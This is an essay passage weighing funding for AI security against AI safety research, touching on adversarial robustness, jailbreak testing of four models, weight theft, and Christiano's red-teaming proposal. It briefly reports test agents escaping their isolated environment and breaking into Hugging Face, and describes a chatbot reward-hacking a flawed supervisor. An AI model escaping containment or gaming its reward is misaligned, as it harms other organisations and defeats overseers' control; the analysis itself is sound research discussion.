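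A well-defined security problem can leave out most of the cost of cyberattacks. ARIA's claim about bounded attack surfaces excludes deceiving employees, misconfiguring systems, tampering with suppliers' products and picking up physical signals from equipment. ARIA estimates that attacks that don't rely on means such as deception or suppliers account for 30–40% of the cost. If verified software stopped all of them, the other 60–70% would remain, and that part of the problem is harder to specify. ARIA still values a complete solution to the well-defined part at a trillion pounds a year or more, which would be an excellent return on £20 million.

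#### Precise problems that stay unsolved

Precision doesn't guarantee a good chance of success either. Researchers have worked for more than ten years on the precisely defined goal of resisting tiny changes to a photograph, and the problem remains largely unsolved. In a talk to alignment researchers, *Some Lessons from Adversarial Machine Learning*, the computer security researcher Nicholas Carlini presented the history of his own field as a warning of what theirs might look like in ten years.

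Companies can also improve at a goal that nobody has defined exactly, such as preventing harmful answers. In July 2026 testers tried to break the safeguards of four leading AI models, treating each model in the same way. They failed with Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol but succeeded with Grok 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, spending less than $300 on each of those two. Some companies had evidently made their models much harder to break than others. A better attack could change the ranking, but the same is true of defences against altered pixels.

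#### Making a vague goal precise

Favouring goals that are already precise would also have been bad advice in 1975, because funders who followed it would have missed the research that made two security goals precise. Before the 1980s, cryptographers had no exact definition of an encryption scheme that hides everything about a message from a realistic attacker, and Goldwasser and Micali had to devise one. Noninterference similarly came from research into what people meant by secrecy.

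Safety researchers have tried to make similar progress. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (Amodei, Olah et al., 2016) divides the general worry that AI systems might cause accidents into five practical research problems. The household robot that broke a vase and the boat that collected points without finishing the race are examples of two of them. *Unsolved Problems in ML Safety* (Hendrycks, Carlini et al., 2021) covers a wider range of hazards and groups the work under four headings, including making systems withstand unusual conditions and monitoring them for problems.

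Neither list is a specification. "Avoid side effects" is a better research problem than "be safe", because researchers can put a robot in a room with a vase and see what it does. But the designer still has to decide which changes to the room count as damage, and every simple rule for this seems to fail in some cases. This research may produce a definition as useful as Goldwasser and Micali's, or it may go on for decades without one. Under the argument from precision, this uncertainty is a reason to spend the money elsewhere, but it is also a reason nobody else is likely to pay for the work.

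Automation strengthens the objection. ARIA stopped paying for machine learning because it expected companies to make the progress anyway. By the same reasoning, if AI systems will soon write most proofs with little effort, public money and human researchers should move to whatever a verifier can't check. Dodds guesses that engineers who could get proofs easily would verify all the simple systems and then get stuck, which supports the same conclusion. Even Dougherty, who has chosen to work on the more precise problems, wants someone to fund an organisation that helps people work out what they want from a system and check that they have written it down correctly.

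### Security as a precondition

Someone who puts security first can argue, without appealing to precision, that safety depends on security. A thief who copies the weights of a carefully trained model can retrain it to undo all of its safety training.

Safety can depend on security even when nobody attacks the system. *AI Safety in a World of Vulnerable Machine Learning Systems* (2023), from the research organisation FAR.AI, argued that every machine learning system of the time was open to attack and that this caused serious problems for plans to align AI. Many of these plans use one AI model to supervise another. Suppose the supervisor scores a chatbot's answers and gives a very high score to a certain meaningless phrase. The chatbot may learn to use the phrase because training pushes it towards high scores. A weakness that a security researcher would look for in the supervisor then spoils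 the chatbot's behaviour. *Useful Does Not Mean Secure* similarly argues that where powerful optimisers are at work, a system has to be secure before anyone can count on it to be useful.

This reply can change the result of the sum. Let d be the chance that attackers undo the results of the safety programme if nobody has funded the security programme. On its own, the safety programme then removes only

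6% × (1 − d)

This is less than the security programme's 5% whenever d is greater than one in six. If d is 1, safety research without security research achieves nothing.

The damage a thief could do is a better reason to put security first than the precision of security goals. It would be just as good a reason if nobody could state those goals exactly, because the thief would do the same damage. But it supports putting only some security work first. Protecting the weights of a model with dangerous abilities seems to qualify, but protecting a company's marketing plans doesn't.

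Security also depends on safety. When OpenAI's test agents got out of their isolated environment and broke into Hugging Face, the agents' behaviour endangered other companies' security. A company whose own agents manage its access controls needs them to behave well, or they may weaken those controls. If failures in either field can undo work in the other, a funder has a reason to support both, and the split should depend on which is currently weaker.

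### Christiano's argument

The alignment researcher Paul Christiano goes further and argues that the two fields have largely the same problems. *Parallels between the AI safety mindset and the security mindset* quotes him as writing that "if something is an alignment problem then it's a security problem", and vice versa. His first reason is that an AI system that works in the real world needs code, hardware and rewards that stay stable under attack. His second is that if an advanced AI system could fail badly on its own, an attacker will probably cause the same failure deliberately first.

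Suppose a model behaves disastrously in response to one question in a billion. Ordinary users might not ask that question for years, but someone who profits from the disaster will search for the question. A developer who has made the model withstand that search has also protected ordinary users from causing the disaster by accident. The same article attributes to Ian Goodfellow, then at OpenAI, the related expectation that people who can solve the security problems will also be able to solve the alignment problems.

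Many safety problems don't fit this pattern because they arise without an attacker. A medical model may do worse for some patients because of skewed records, and a robot may break a vase to save two seconds. Some critics also object to treating alignment as a contest, because the mathematical laws that govern how a model learns don't adapt to a defence as attackers do. On this view, a developer faces an opponent only after creating a misaligned system, and the main task is to understand training well enough to avoid creating one.

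If Christiano is right, alignment researchers have a reason to study security problems, and he advises them not to shy away from these. But his argument would also weaken the argument from precision, which depends on security goals being different from alignment goals. If alignment problems are security problems, then some security goals are as vague as alignment goals.

His proposal for testing models illustrates this. A red team gets access to a trained model and looks for a believable situation in which it would fail disastrously. The developer trains the model on any example the team finds, and the process repeats until the team can't find any more. This is a security exercise, with attackers, a defence and a stopping point, but it can't start until somebody tells the red team what counts as a disaster.
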